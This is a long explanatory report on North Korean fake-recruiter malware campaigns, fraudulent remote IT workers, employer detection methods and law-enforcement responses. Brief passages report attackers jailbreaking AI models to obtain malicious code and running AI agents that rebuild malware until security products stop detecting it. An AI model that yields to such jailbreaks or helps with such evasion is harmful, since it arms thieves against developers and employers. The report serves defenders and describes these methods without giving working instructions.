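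The attackers sometimes approach people who are well placed to detect them. Elastic Security Labs, a software company's research team, discovered one version of the malware after someone posted a fake job and coding challenge in Elastic's own community Slack workspace. The malware was inside image files.

A candidate who takes the test on a work computer can also expose their employer, because programmers' machines often hold source code, cloud passwords and the keys that prove software is genuine. Microsoft therefore advises developers to use a temporary virtual machine with no access to company systems. In one case Hutchins describes, the damage may have spread further. On 9 March 2026, malware from the campaign infected a user with the same full name as the developer of fast-draft, an add-on for code editors. Nine days later it emerged that attackers had used fast-draft to install malware.

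### What OtterCookie does

OtterCookie is the backdoor that Microsoft sees most often in Contagious Interview. When it appeared in September 2024, it could run the attackers' commands and search for cryptocurrency keys. Its developers have since added modules that copy documents, images, source code and saved passwords. The malware also records what the user copies to the clipboard, and the attackers can install ordinary software packages to log keystrokes and take screenshots. OtterCookie checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, which researchers often use to study malware. It sends stolen files out as normal-looking web traffic.

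The attackers may then install InvisibleFerret, a second backdoor written in a different programming language, to keep their access. Hutchins also found OtterCookie in the same coding test as BeaverTail, an older program with almost identical features. He suspects that OtterCookie is a backup in case security software catches BeaverTail.

The operators control infected computers through private websites. Hutchins reconstructed what they see by taking apart the sites' code and rebuilding the sites with made-up data. An operator can browse a victim's folders and run commands in real time, much as if the files were on the operator's own computer.

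He estimated that in three months one group had copied the details of cryptocurrency wallets holding as much as $12 million. The group may not have been able to take all of that money, since some owners may have protected theirs with a separate hardware device that the thieves would also have needed.

### How the group relates to the IT workers

Microsoft's March report on AI introduces Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet together as remote IT worker activity, but then describes Jasper Sleet getting jobs and Coral Sleet writing malware. Other researchers also disagree about how to divide this activity between groups. *DeceptiveDevelopment and North Korean IT workers* (Havránek and Kálnai, 2025), from the security firm ESET, covers the fake recruiters and the workers together. *NICKEL ALLEY strategy*, from the security firm Sophos, attributes Contagious Interview activity to a group it calls Nickel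 Alley.

Hutchins tracks a group he calls HexagonalRodent, which uses OtterCookie, and places it within CrowdStrike's Famous Chollima with medium to high confidence. He has seen no evidence that its members take jobs now, but he suspects that they may have started as fraudulent IT workers and moved on to malware, which could be how the two activities became separate. Such a move would be fairly easy, because someone who has spent years applying for programming jobs knows how recruiters write and what a coding test looks like. Both kinds of fraud also need convincing personas, and Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet both study job adverts to build them.

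Several North Korean groups use OtterCookie, in different versions, so finding it on a computer doesn't show that Coral Sleet put it there. Microsoft attributed some OtterCookie code to Coral Sleet, but its article on Contagious Interview, published five days later, does not name the group. HexagonalRodent may be part of Coral Sleet, overlap with it or be a separate team that shares its tools.

A fake interview isn't enough to identify the group either. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes how thieves reached the cryptocurrency exchange Binance through one of its engineers. In September 2026 the engineer interviewed for a job that did not exist, met the hiring company's supposed chief executive on a video call and downloaded a malicious project. The FBI blamed the theft on a North Korean group, which The Hacker News' *FBI Says North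 Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) identifies as TraderTraitor. North Korea denied the accusation. Hutchins distinguishes TraderTraitor, which makes carefully targeted attacks on large exchanges, from HexagonalRodent, which infects as many individual developers as it can.

### AI-written malware and fake companies

According to Microsoft, Coral Sleet uses AI coding tools to write, improve and rewrite parts of its malware. Security software recognises known malware partly by patterns in its code, and a rewritten version that does the same thing may not match them. A model can also help find errors or translate a program into another programming language. Coral Sleet got some of its malicious code by jailbreaking AI models.

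Microsoft linked these tools to "rapid capability growth", but did not publish counts of new versions from before and after the group adopted the tools. Some changes to the malware don't require AI. For example, the latest version of OtterCookie, which Microsoft has tracked since October 2025, has the same core functions but hides its code much more thoroughly. Hutchins found that the attackers use a commercial product to hide the code.

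Coral Sleet also used agentic AI to build fake company websites, set up remote servers, and quickly test and release malware. Microsoft called this a "fully AI-enabled workflow", which seems to mean that AI tools helped with every step, not that AI ran the attacks, since people still made the decisions.

Coral Sleet hosts much of this material on development platforms, which programmers use to build and publish websites. The group has used these platforms to prepare and test attacks and to send instructions to infected computers. A page on a well-known platform looks more trustworthy than one on an obscure server. Companies can't easily block the whole platform because their own staff may need it. If the platform removes one site, the group can quickly put up another.

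Hutchins describes HexagonalRodent's fake companies in more detail. Some had an invented leadership team, with a LinkedIn account for each executive. Many of the portraits were AI-generated, and others were photographs of real people taken from social media. The group advertised jobs on cryptocurrency careers sites and answered applicants from a company email address. It registered one of the companies in Mexico.

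Another fake company, AI Health Chains, used an AI design service to make its website, whose home page showed an AI-generated video of laboratory workers. Hutchins confirmed that the company's coding tests contained BeaverTail and OtterCookie, although he could not tie the site to HexagonalRodent. These front companies took a lot of time and money to establish, and a single applicant who became suspicious could expose one. AI makes the website and portraits easy to replace, but a company registration or an established LinkedIn profile is harder.

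Several applicants have also used AI against the attackers, asking a model to inspect the coding test before they ran it. The leading models often found the malicious code easily, and some of these applicants then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Hutchins later saw members of the group ask American AI models to check their own tests for malware, probably to find out what a suspicious applicant's model would detect.

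### Signs that AI wrote the code

Microsoft based part of its case on the appearance of the code. One comment in a piece of Coral Sleet's malware, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", sounds like a chatbot explaining a decision to the person who asked for the program. Microsoft listed five such signs, all of which can have other causes.

| Sign in the code | Why it suggests AI | What else could explain it |
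| --- | --- | --- |
| Emoji such as green ticks | Some AI tools add them, and they are slow to type on a computer | The programmer copied them from another project |
| Conversational comments | People who write malware by hand rarely explain it | The code came from a tutorial, or a team shares it |
| Long names that state the obvious | Models tend to spell out what each part does | The programmer learned to write that way |
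| Needless layers and modules | Models often build more structure than a small task needs | The programmer planned to reuse the parts |
| Several names for the same thing | A model may choose a new name each time it writes a part | Different people wrote different parts |

Several of these signs together are more persuasive than one, but they don't show how much of a program a model wrote. Someone may have pasted a single AI-written function into code they wrote by hand. A proper test would count how often each sign appears in malware and in programs of known authorship. Neither Microsoft nor Hutchins reports such a test.

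The signs are even less useful for deciding whether a program is malicious. Ordinary developers use the same coding tools, so harmless software contains the same ticks and wordy comments. A company that searched its computers for them would mostly find its own programmers' work.

Microsoft was more careful in its article on Contagious Interview. It found emoji, tutorial-style comments and an unfilled placeholder for a secret key in FlexibleFerret, another of the campaign's backdoors, and clumsy error handling in a different program. Microsoft wrote that these features "may indicate" the use of tools that speed up development, but mainly showed that the attackers were working quickly. But a caption in the article calls the FlexibleFerret code "AI-assisted".

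A lack of signs of AI use in code isn't evidence of a human author either. The software that attackers use to hide how their malware works also removes comments and restructures the code, which destroys most of those signs. For this reason, Hutchins could not tell whether AI had helped to write the original BeaverTail or OtterCookie. He found emoji and step-by-step comments in an early version of the small program that loads the malware, but called this "not a smoking gun".

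He had much better evidence for two newer tools that HexagonalRodent was still developing, one of them a website for viewing victims' recorded keystrokes. The group had accidentally leaked some of the prompts it used to create them. These prompts show that a model wrote both tools, regardless of what the code looks like.

Hutchins wrote that HexagonalRodent made heavy use of generative AI, including ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, but OpenAI described "limited ChatGPT usage" and found no new capabilities. OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had asked about subjects with legitimate uses, such as password recovery, server security and recovering cryptocurrency wallets. It said its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests.

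These accounts are compatible because the group used several products and OpenAI can see only how its own were used. Cursor was also in contact with other model providers about the case. OpenAI's description is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT wrote much of the malware, but it doesn't cover what other models produced.

Hutchins summarises a case from Anthropic's August 2025 report in which North Korean operators opened Claude accounts, probably to improve the malware BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret. Anthropic already knew of the operators and banned the accounts before they sent any prompts. This is evidence that the operators wanted to use Claude, but Claude wrote no malware for them in this case.

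### Agentic AI since March 2026

When Microsoft described Coral Sleet's use of agentic AI in March 2026, it had not seen attackers use such systems on a large scale. A few weeks later, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described attacks that typically involved a person, rather than campaigns run entirely by AI.

That assessment is now out of date for attackers in general. In September 2026, Anthropic described cyber operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it. Some groups ran teams of AI agents for hours or days at a time to find weaknesses, break in and steal data from several victims at once. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

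A Russian espionage group in the same report used agents for malware testing similar to what Microsoft attributed to Coral Sleet. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. This can make detecting a particular version less useful, because the attackers may have a replacement ready before defenders finish responding.

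None of Anthropic's cyber cases involves a North Korean group, however. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they don't show how common these methods are. North Korean groups could easily adopt them, because some of the attackers used agent software that anyone can download. But the public evidence that Coral Sleet uses agentic AI still comes mainly from Microsoft's brief description in March.

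The attackers in the Binance theft also used one of the company's own AI tools. On 20 October 2026, they used it and an infected computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they moved more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of the company's wallets in four minutes. Microsoft had warned in March that attackers were beginning to exploit AI systems inside the companies they targeted. But the attackers had first got into Binance through a tampered download in June and the fake interview in September, neither of which requires AI.

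### Stolen video in fake calls

On 12 November 2026, the FBI announced that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months through fake video calls, a scheme it calls FaceStealer. Investigators had seized more than 900 webcam recordings of victims, according to *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026).

The hackers copy passwords and messages from a computer they have already infected, and secretly record its owner through the webcam while the owner waits to join a call. They then take over the owner's account on a service such as Telegram, LinkedIn or Slack and invite the owner's friends and colleagues to a meeting, using the old messages to write a believable invitation. The link leads to an imitation of Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, where the next victim sees the recording of someone they know.

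A few seconds later, the victim sees an error message that nobody can hear them, and the supposed fix installs malware. The fake fault also gives the victim an innocent explanation for why the friend, who is only a recording, doesn't answer. Meanwhile the site records the new victim, and the hackers can use that video to deceive the victim's own contacts.

Much of this needs no AI because the face on screen is real, unlike in the live face swaps used in job interviews. But the Justice Department said the hackers also use AI to make deepfake videos of well-known people, often from the cryptocurrency industry. These would be useful when the hackers have no recording of anyone the victim trusts.

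The FBI blames North Korean hackers for FaceStealer. The Hacker News links the activity to BlueNoroff, a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet and that is separate from Coral Sleet. It also notes that parts of the scheme match GhostCall, a campaign that the security company Kaspersky described in October 2025.

By the FBI's figure, FaceStealer brought in about $270 million a year, less than MSMT's lowest estimate of the IT workers' 2024 earnings. The total includes thefts that used real recordings as well as deepfakes, so it can't be used as an estimate of what North Korea has stolen with AI.

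## How employers detect fake workers

A fake employee leaves traces in several departments. The recruitment system records where the application came from, payroll has the bank details, and IT can see where the employee signs in and what they have plugged into the laptop. Honest remote workers leave many of the same traces and far outnumber fake ones, so the hard part is judging how much any one trace means.

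### Before the interview

In April 2026, Microsoft described how Jasper Sleet's job hunting shows up in Workday, a widely used system for recruitment, staff records and payroll. A company can connect Workday to its public careers page and log the requests the page sends to Workday when an applicant uploads a CV or answers a questionnaire. Honest applicants generate the same requests, but Jasper Sleet stood out because several outside accounts made the same set of requests in a repeating pattern, and because the activity came from internet addresses and email accounts that Microsoft had already linked to the group.

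The searches Microsoft published for its customers start from a list of suspicious addresses, so they only find workers who reuse an address that an investigator has already exposed. The repeating pattern could reveal workers who aren't on the list, but people who use software to apply for dozens of jobs might produce a similar pattern. Microsoft didn't report how often that happened or how many fake applicants it found. After the application, a company can also compare the list with the senders of interview emails, the outside accounts on video calls and whoever signs the offer letter online.

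Employers can more easily check for shared contact details. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reports that workers put the same phone numbers and email addresses on CVs for supposedly different people. Many of the phone numbers were internet-based, which are easy to get and not tied to a place. The FBI advises employers to search their own records for other applicants with the same contact details or CV text. This takes little effort and treats every applicant the same way.

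References need similar care, because fake workers use their personas to vouch for one another. Microsoft recommends speaking to referees by phone or video instead of only by email. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, advises employers to find the referee's contact details independently, so that the applicant can't supply a colleague's number. It also recommends looking more closely at applications for any job that a suspected worker has just left, because the same team may apply again under a new name, with a CV based on what it learned about the company.

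AI has made some older signs less useful. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI and its foreign partners listed profiles that read like bad machine translation as a warning sign, but added that workers can use language models to write convincing ones. A model can't supply a new phone number or bank account for each persona, so reused details of that kind are now a better clue than clumsy English.

The same alert lists warning signs for freelance marketplaces: several accounts that share an identity document or internet address, a payment account in someone else's name, and unnaturally long working hours. Under the alert, a combination of these signs indicates a possible fake worker, but no single sign is proof, because people in one household or office also share an internet address.

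### Between the offer and the first day

The worker now needs the company's laptop to reach a facilitator, who may live far from the person whose identity the worker is using. In July 2025 the FBI advised companies to send equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents, and to ask for further proof if the employee wants it sent elsewhere. It also advised them to withhold access to their systems until the background check is complete. The advice is to ask for proof rather than withdraw the offer because many honest people have moved since they got their driving licence. The address check will miss a facilitator who has lent the worker their own identity and gives their real address.

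The FBI recommends checking payroll records for employees who share bank details or change accounts often, because banks keep closing the fake workers' accounts. Microsoft has seen new hires set up their pay in Workday from internet addresses it associates with Jasper Sleet.

Employers may not learn much by asking an employee to explain something odd. Recorded Future found that workers had used Google Translate to prepare excuses for using personal devices and bank accounts. A request for something the employer can check, such as proof of a new address, is harder to prepare for.

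### Signs on the job

Once the employee starts work, the company can set up alerts for impossible travel, meaning sign-ins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. Microsoft saw a spike in these alerts among suspected workers during their first months. A laptop farm should prevent them, since the laptop never leaves the country, but a worker who also opens company email on a computer abroad signs in from a second location. VPNs cause the same alerts for honest staff, because the software records the VPN server's location instead of the person's.

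*Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes accounts that signed in from American or other Western internet addresses and later from Russian or Chinese ones. It also describes a single device that confirmed logins for several employees of the same company. Many companies ask staff to confirm each login on a second device, usually their phone. These employees were probably personas run by the same person or team, although a hacker who had taken over the device could produce the same records.

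The analysts reported that their team protected more than 40 organisations and sent over 200 notifications. A company can receive several notifications, and some were general warnings, so neither figure is a count of confirmed fake workers. Customers disabled some contractors' accounts. Resetting a password may not be enough to lock someone out, because a browser that is already signed in can sometimes stay signed in.

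Remote-control programs such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer are only a weak sign of a fake worker, because IT helpdesks use them too. Microsoft considers them more suspicious when they appear as soon as the laptop arrives and the employee also uses a VPN. KVM-over-IP devices need no program on the laptop, but the laptop may still record that someone has plugged one in. The FBI has also seen workers control the employer's laptop from another laptop they bought for the purpose, so a search for well-known KVM products will miss some of these workers.

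Working hours can also help employers spot fake workers. Someone who claims to live in Texas but is most active in the middle of the night there may be in Asia, though they may also work at night for ordinary reasons, such as caring for small children during the day.

### Huntress's five cases

The security company Huntress helped its customers investigate five likely North Korean workers in 2026, three from February and two in August. Its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes the evidence in detail. The jobs were in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine, so employers who watch only their programmers could miss such workers.

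An Australian customer of Huntress already suspected the three healthcare employees, who claimed to be Chinese. Their accounts repeatedly signed in through Astrill, the VPN that North Korean workers favour, and through a service that rents out other people's internet addresses. In six months of records, Huntress found that less than half of each account's activity fell within expected business hours and that activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. That is also 8 a.m. in Shenzhen and mid-morning in Sydney, as Huntress more or less acknowledges, so the peak is very weak evidence that the employees were North Korean.

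The documents are much better evidence. Two of the three had stored photographs of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill in their work accounts. Each set looked plausible, but side by side they had far too much in common:

- Shenzhen had issued both passports, one day apart.
- The identity cards came from the same police station and were valid for exactly the same period.
- Both people supposedly lived on the same street.
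- Someone had photographed the two passports eight minutes apart, at the same angle, with the same model of iPhone.
- The phone's clock was set to UTC+3, which is Moscow time and five hours behind China.

The photographs of the backs of the two identity cards showed matching damage, and Huntress thought they probably showed the same card. The electricity bills resembled an online template. They contained the non-words "dlutter" and "hassic", where the original had "clutter" and "hassle", and they linked to the website of a power company in Arizona. An employer who received only one set of documents might have noticed the problems with the bill but could not have discovered the matching damage. Huntress describes no documents for the third employee, so the published case against that person depends on internet connections, working hours and the association with the other two.

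Another security firm warned a financial services company about the fourth worker, who had just joined. Huntress installed its software about a week after the key events, but Windows had recorded them. A contractor set up the laptop on 24 July, and the new employee began signing in on 27 July. On 31 July someone connected the laptop to a travel router for several hours, perhaps while moving it, and then to a home Wi-Fi network called "Pickle_Rick". Less than four and a half hours later, someone attached a PiKVM, a common KVM-over-IP device. Within 15 minutes the laptop was on a wired connection, and it never used Wi-Fi again. Huntress thought this might mean the laptop had become part of a laptop farm.

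The worker spent that evening testing the sound and microphone, and on 3 August looked up the laptop's public internet address minutes before a Zoom meeting. Later that day an unknown person uploaded a portrait to a file-sharing site, and the worker downloaded it within minutes. Huntress found that it was a photo of a real GitHub user with the face altered. The next day the laptop registered a video capture device, which lets footage from another source appear in a call as webcam video. When Huntress reported its doubts, the employer said that the worker had also refused to show the room and was reluctant to appear on camera.

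Huntress then searched other customers' computers for the same two devices and found the fifth worker, a sales or marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. The worker's identity documents probably belonged to a real person and had valid numbers that would have passed a records check. The name, date of birth and location matched those of someone whose police mugshot was online, but the face was different and the signatures looked digitally added. The worker had also installed tools for English translation and pronunciation, and had posted links and passwords for weekly Zoom meetings on a public website.

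Four of the five investigations began because somebody was suspicious, so they show how to confirm a suspicion better than how to find a worker nobody suspects. The search that found the fifth is more encouraging, but Huntress doesn't say how many computers with these devices belonged to honest people, such as IT staff who manage machines remotely. Without that number, it is hard to judge how well the search works. Huntress also calls the five only "likely" North Koreans, and the evidence that some of them were using false identities is stronger than the evidence of where they came from.

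### Combining weak signs

Microsoft has automated part of this work with machine-learning software that flags accounts for its analysts. The software combines many of the signs already described, including impossible travel, most often between a Western country and China or Russia. If an analyst confirms the suspicion, the customer receives a warning about a risky sign-in.

Microsoft can compare sign-ins at many organisations, so an address that looks harmless to one employer may already have appeared at another. By June 2025 the company had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that it knew North Korean workers had created. It has not published how many accounts its analysts review and clear, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the system is. If the system learned from confirmed cases, it will be best at finding workers who behave like those already caught.

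The FBI recommends much the same approach to employers and calls it "identity in depth". The phrase adapts an idea from computer security, where a company layers several defences because any one may fail. Here the layers are identity checks, access limits and repeated verification, all of which continue for as long as the person works there.

The FBI wants employers to look for combinations of behaviour that "may be innocuous individually" rather than rely on a single sign, because the workers' methods vary and overlap heavily with ordinary remote work. A fixed rule is also easy to get round once people know about it. For example, a new employee might have the laptop sent to a different address, change bank account in the second week, install remote-control software and sign in from another country. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but the four together deserve a closer look.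 In many companies HR would know about the first, payroll about the second and IT about the others, which is why the FBI tells departments to share what they see.

### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

A check that seems accurate can still flag far more honest applicants than fake ones when fakes are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs at a company and 20 of them are fake. A check that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest applicants will flag 18 fakes and 499 honest people. Only about 3.5 per cent of the people it flags are fake.

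The company could add more checks of the same quality. The results improve quickly if the checks are independent, meaning that an honest person who fails one is no more likely than anyone else to fail another.

| Who gets flagged | Fakes (out of 20) | Honest applicants (out of 9,980) | Share of those flagged who are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who fails one check | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
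| Anyone who fails both of two checks | 16 | 25 | 39% |
| Anyone who fails at least two of three checks | 19 | 72 | 21% |

Requiring two failures raises the share of fakes among flagged people to about 39 per cent, because only one honest person in 400 fails both checks. But the company misses about four fakes instead of two. The last row, which is closest to identity in depth, uses three checks and flags anyone who fails at least two. The company then catches more fakes than it did with one check and flags about a seventh as many honest people.

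In practice, warning signs are seldom independent. A single VPN can trigger alerts for impossible travel, a foreign address and a suspicious internet provider. Suppose half of the honest people who fail the first check also fail the second because of such an overlap. The two checks together would then flag about 250 honest applicants, instead of the 25 expected if the checks were independent, and the share of fakes among those flagged would fall from 39 per cent to about 6. Several checks can also miss a fake worker for the same reason. An American facilitator with a genuine licence and home address could get a worker past the document, delivery and location checks. A company therefore learns more from signs with different causes, such as a reused phone number and a KVM-over-IP device, than from three alerts about the same connection.

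The result also depends on what share of applicants are fake, which nobody knows. If 1,000 out of 10,000 were fake, the same single check would flag 900 fakes and 450 honest people, so two-thirds of those flagged would be fake. The share may be closer to that for some remote programming jobs, because the one cell Nisos studied sent almost 167,000 applications in nine months. It should be far lower among existing employees, because most fake applicants never get a job.

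Published figures on suspicious applications count those with warning signs, not confirmed fakes. Gerut's Fortune article *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (2026) reports a finding by the start-up Endorsed. A press release about the story, North Texas e-News' *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano,' make sure he’s not actually ‘Dave’* (2026), gives the proportion as 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, 44 per cent a year later and 47 per cent in the latest estimate. How many applicants are fake depends on how accurate the signs are. If the signs caught 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest applicants, a result of 47 per cent would mean that about half of the applicants were fake. If they wrongly flagged 40 per cent of honest applicants, about 14 per cent would be fake. Matthew Rodgers, whose company sells background checks,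 warns in the press release that employers shouldn't read the figure and "start assuming every remote developer is suspicious".

### The cost to honest people

In the example with one check, the company flags about 28 honest people for every fake it catches. Another video call would only inconvenience them, but if the company rejects everyone it flags, 499 honest people lose a chance of a job and never learn why. The FBI warned in October 2026 that aggressive measures carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" that could harm real employees and filter out good candidates. It asks companies to review cases properly and adjust their checks according to the results. To do that, a company has to record the people it cleared as well as the ones it caught.

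Genuine remote workers are the most likely to be wrongly suspected, because many of them use VPNs, travel, keep odd hours and sometimes turn the camera off, which are also signs of a fake worker. In-person checks are harder to fake, but they may cost someone who lives a day's journey from the office a day's pay and a flight.

Some managers may start to distrust anyone with a Chinese surname, because some of the workers pose as Chinese and several of the technical signs involve Chinese phone numbers or sign-ins from China. Surnames would be a poor test, since North Korean workers also use American, Serbian and Ukrainian identities, and the person on the call may be Iranian.

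Treating applicants as suspect because of their accent or apparent ethnicity would probably be illegal in the United States. *IER's Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the Justice Department, says national origin discrimination includes treating people differently because of their accent, or because they look or sound "foreign". Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar jobs and to write down objective reasons for each decision, such as mismatched documents or an unexplained location. They say accent, surname and apparent ethnicity should play no part.

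The FBI lists requiring a US passport or several forms of identification among the measures that make things harder for North Korean workers, but this is awkward to combine with federal rules on hiring documents. American employers must complete Form I-9, which confirms that a new employee may work in the country, and the Justice Department says the employee chooses which of the accepted documents to show for it. An employer can't demand a particular document, or use someone's citizenship or national origin as a reason to ask for extra documents or reject ones that reasonably appear genuine. Requiring a US passport from everyone would also shut out permanent residents and refugees who may legally work, and the law allows citizens-only hiring only where another law, an official order or a government contract requires it.

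Employers may ask for some documents for purposes other than the I-9, such as a Social Security card for payroll. The Justice Department suggests keeping those requests separate from the I-9 and explaining them. The easiest way to follow both sets of advice seems to be an identity check that accepts several kinds of document, covers everyone in similar jobs and is separate from the I-9. The FBI also recommends E-Verify, a government service that compares a new employee's details with official records. But the Justice Department warns that an employer may be discriminating if it uses citizenship or national origin to decide which new hires to check, or to delay someone's start while they correct a mismatch.

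Checks for fake workers can wrongly flag people whose identities were stolen. Some companies keep lists of names that North Korean workers have used, but many of those names belong to real people who may apply for jobs themselves. The FBI calls such lists unreliable, partly for this reason. Checking whether someone seems to work at several companies at once has the same flaw, since the records may include jobs that someone else took in the victim's name. In May 2024 the FBI suggested that people protect themselves with Self-Lock, an E-Verify feature meant to stop others from using their identity to get work. It can help only when the employer uses E-Verify.

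## Account bans, prosecutions and sanctions

After a company dismisses a fake worker, the worker can still apply elsewhere. To make the scheme itself harder to run, platforms can close workers' accounts, police can arrest their American helpers, and finance ministries can shut money launderers out of the banking system. Most of the workers live in China, Russia or North Korea, so these measures usually reach them only through the accounts and people they depend on.

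### Closing accounts

OpenAI banned dozens of accounts in the case it described in February 2025, and Anthropic banned a "large number" that year. Microsoft had suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts by June 2025, and in March 2026 it said it had disrupted "thousands" of accounts. The later figure may include the earlier 3,000, so the two figures don't show whether Microsoft was closing accounts faster.

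The companies often recognise an account because it resembles one already exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic relied partly on what others had reported, and Microsoft looks for habits and internet addresses it has seen before. A worker who uses a new address and asks only for help with an email gives all three much less evidence.

A ban does more harm to workers when the account is hard to replace. The cell that Nisos studied bought accounts and identity details for $20 to $200 an item, so losing one was a minor expense. A profile with years of history takes much longer to replace. That is probably why workers pay to use facilitators' personal social media and professional networking accounts, a practice the FBI reported in October 2026. The FBI also found that workers go through bank accounts, street addresses and social media accounts unusually quickly, partly because of bans.

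Some account bans evidently do disrupt these schemes. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI's finding that paid facilitators had threatened, in person, companies that removed accounts linked to the workers. The facilitators would have had little reason to do this if those accounts could be replaced for $20.

A user banned from one AI service can also move to another. Investigators have found the workers using ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and the code editor Cursor, sometimes several within one team. Each company can close accounts on its own service, but it sees only the work done there. If a worker runs a downloadable model on their own computer, its developer can't see the requests or cut off access. The published investigations don't establish how many workers use such models. If bans lead more workers to use them, investigators will lose a source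 of evidence, since much of what they know about AI-written CVs comes from accounts that OpenAI watched and then closed.

### Prosecuting the helpers

Prosecution can have a more lasting effect than an account ban, because a facilitator in prison can't just open a new account. On 30 June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, along with two sets of charges.

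The larger case concerned two men from New Jersey, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang. According to the indictment, their group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024, and brought in more than $5 million. The two men created shell companies with websites to make the workers seem to work for legitimate American businesses. Kejia Wang travelled to China to meet the overseas partners. One of those partners allegedly opened files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole technical data covered by US arms export rules.

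The other indictment named four North Koreans who had worked as a team in the United Arab Emirates. Two of them allegedly stole cryptocurrency from employers that had come to trust them. One took about $740,000 by altering the code of two of his employer's smart contracts, and the other took about $175,000. The second man's employer had also hired another member of the team on his recommendation.

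In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in cases that affected more than 136 companies. Three defendants in Georgia had lent their identities to North Korean IT workers and hosted laptops for them, and two had also taken drug tests on the workers' behalf. Their scheme ran for about three years and earned $1.28 million in wages. Alexander Travis, who was in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,397, Jason Salazar at least $4,500 and Audricus Phagnasay at least $3,450.

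Courts have since sentenced several of the facilitators in these and earlier cases.

| Facilitator | What he did | Companies affected | Prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen American identities | 40 | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | Supplied workers through his own company, hosted laptops | More than 64 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | Hosted laptops in Nashville | At least 4 | 18 months |

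The Justice Department reported Didenko's sentence in *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. It reported Knoot's and Prince's sentences in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, published on 6 May 2026. The department counted Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth U.S.-based "laptop farmers" sentenced in five months.

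According to the same announcement, the companies in Knoot's case paid the workers more than $250,000 and then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. In Prince's case, the companies paid about $943,000 in wages and more than $1 million for the clean-up. Totals that count only North Korea's earnings leave out more than half of the companies' losses in both cases.

Knoot received $15,100 for his part and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. That sentence should deter people who know about his case from doing the same for similar money, but the workers look for people who don't know or won't ask. The FBI reports that they seek out Americans in financial trouble who are likely to follow instructions without question. They have also threatened some facilitators with violence to stop them from leaving, so a person who works out what is going on may be afraid to quit.

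The workers and organisers abroad are much harder to arrest. The Wang indictment also charged six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals, and the National Law Review reported that eight indicted co-conspirators were still at large. None of the four North Koreans was in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges against them, and North Korea is very unlikely to hand over its own citizens. Distance alone doesn't protect a facilitator, though. Polish police arrested Didenko, and he was in the United States within eight months.

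In the most recent large operation, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges on 13 October 2026 against 14 people over a scheme that had earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies. Agents had arrested two of them, both Americans. Ten others were in China, and the names of the last two remained under seal. The FBI had also raided more than 40 homes in Texas in late September and seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices. Greig reports that much of the indictment concerns another American, whom prosecutors did not charge, and that the department wouldn't say whether the two arrests were connected to the Texas raids.

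An FBI official said that each laptop from those raids "potentially represents one company" that had hired a North Korean, according to North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026). The total of 187 includes KVM devices as well as laptops, so it isn't a count of companies.

### Sanctions on the people who move the money

The people who move a salary from an American bank account to North Korea may have had no part in running a laptop farm. US sanctions on these people freeze any property they have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for them can lose its accounts at American banks, which it may need for payments in dollars.

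On 12 March 2026 the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on six people and two companies. One of the companies, Amnokgang Technology Development Company, manages teams of North Korean IT workers abroad. The other belongs to Nguyen Quang Viet, a Vietnamese businessman who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years. The Treasury also named Yun Song Guk, who led a group of freelance IT workers in Boten, Laos, and two men who helped him with payments and contracts.

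The last two people on the list were associates of Kim Se Un, a North Korean already under US sanctions, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs*. One of them, Do Phi Khanh, acted as Kim's proxy and probably let him open bank accounts in Do's name. This helps evade sanctions because a bank that checks its customers against the list will be looking for Kim's name. The Treasury can add proxies to the list as it finds them, but usually only after the money has moved.

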